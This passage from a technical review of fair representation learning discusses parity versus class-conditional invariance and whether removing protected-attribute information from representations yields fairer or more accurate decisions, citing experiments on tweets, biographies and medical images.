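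Ekanayake and colleagues chose parity as their training goal for this reason, and because some applications require equal access to positive decisions. Labels can also be missing. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that an outcome can often be observed only after a particular decision. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't directly measure its error rates among the applicants it refused.

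Parity corrects the number of approvals, but the wrong people may still be approved. Suppose that 20 of 100 people from the group with the biased records have a positive label, and 40 of the other 80 deserve one. A model trained on the records can identify the 20 but may be unable to tell which of the others are deserving. If parity requires 60 approvals, the lender approves the 20 and picks another 40 more or less at random, about 20 of whom are deserving. This doubles the number of deserving people approved from 20 to 40, but the lender also approves 20 undeserving people and rejects 20 deserving ones. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) warns that forcing parity on a classifier that lacks the necessary information can lead to unfair treatment. It still recommends considering parity where there is an additional argument for it.

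The data owner may also not know the later task. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024), for example, one team in a company cleans customer data for several others. The owner can't match distributions within each label if nobody has chosen the labels yet. Class-conditional invariance for loan repayment would not equalise error rates in a later model that predicts insurance claims. Marginal invariance needs no task labels, an advantage that McNamara and colleagues also mention.

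An owner who distrusts the labels or doesn't have them has a reason to prefer marginal invariance to class-conditional invariance, though Parikh and colleagues see none. Their advice seems right for a single known task with reliable labels, since equal error rates then have a clear meaning and enforcing them usually reduces accuracy less. An owner who doesn't know the task can't know in advance how much accuracy marginal invariance will sacrifice. By the error bound, there may be no loss if the two groups have equal base rates, but if their base rates are 0.2 and 0.6, their error rates must add up to at least 0.4.

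### Whether less leakage brings fairer decisions

Researchers often remove the protected attribute in the hope that the model's decisions will become fairer. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this with eight training methods in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*. The tasks were again to predict sentiment from tweets, with dialect as the protected attribute, and profession from short biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. For each model, they trained a new neural-network probe and compared the probe's accuracy with the difference between the groups' true positive rates, taking the root mean square over the labels. The table shows the results for six of the methods, in percent.

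| Method | Tweets: probe | Tweets: gap | Biographies: probe | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| Linear erasure | 86.7 | 14.4 | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| Resampling the training data | 88.4 | 9.4 | 98.0 | 10.5 |
| Classifier that receives the group | 100.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| Contrastive training | 54.2 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 |

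Contrastive training, proposed by Shen and colleagues, pulls together the vectors of people with the same label and mixes those of different groups. Its representations leaked the least information about the group on both datasets, but its decisions on the biographies were slightly less fair than the ordinary model's. A classifier that received the group as an input was among the fairest on both datasets, although its representation revealed the group every time.

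The correlation between low leakage and fair decisions was 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies. These figures are less precise than they look, because Shen and colleagues calculated them from artificial points. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the results of each of five families of methods and drew 20,000 points from each distribution. The extra points add no evidence, and with so few methods a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. The individual comparisons in the table are more informative.

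The results are consistent with the link between leakage and parity, which concerns the classifier with the largest parity gap that can be built on a representation. Every combination of dialect and sentiment was equally common in the test tweets, so a classifier's parity gap can't exceed the gap in the table. The classifier that received the group had a parity gap of at most about 0.10, but someone else could use the same vectors to build one with a gap of 1.

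The X-ray models show the same weak connection between the probe's AUROC and the parity gap. The weakest matching reduced the probe's AUROC for sex from 0.978 to 0.693, but the parity gap fell only from 0.147 to 0.132. The strongest matching removed almost all of the remaining gap, though it lowered the AUROC only a little further, to 0.623. Someone who tracked only the probe would have expected most of the fairness improvement to come from the weakest matching.

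Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, asked instead whether removal makes predictions more accurate for each group. They separate features caused by the disease, such as a skin lesion, from features caused by group membership, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. They call data unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known.

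If the training data is unbiased, a well-trained model doesn't use the group features, so there is nothing to remove. If it is biased, the group features help to predict the labels, both in training and in test data with the same bias. Removing group information that the model would otherwise encode therefore also removes some information about the label, unless the training and test populations differ. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which was only about 0.01 AUROC on the X-rays. It also assumes that ordinary models don't use uninformative features, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model with too little training data may do so.

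They ran 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and eye images, covering eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. When the training and test data came from the same population, adversarial training never clearly improved accuracy for either group. They then added one of three biases to the training data for one group and tested on unaltered images:

- blurring half of the images with disease;
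- removing half of the patients with disease;
- labelling half of the patients with disease as healthy.

Adversarial training improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the images were blurred and the group was easy to recognise. When the group was hard to recognise, adversarial training made predictions worse for both groups, perhaps because the features that revealed the group were also needed for the diagnosis. A class-conditional version of the method showed the same trends.

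The wrongly labelled images are the most relevant to the case for parity, because they imitate records that under-report one group. Adversarial training helped little on these images, so removing group information doesn't reliably correct for biased labels. But Jones and colleagues chose the adversary's weight by checking that the adversary itself did no better than always guessing the larger group. A newly trained probe might still have recovered the attribute, in which case the experiment tested incomplete removal.
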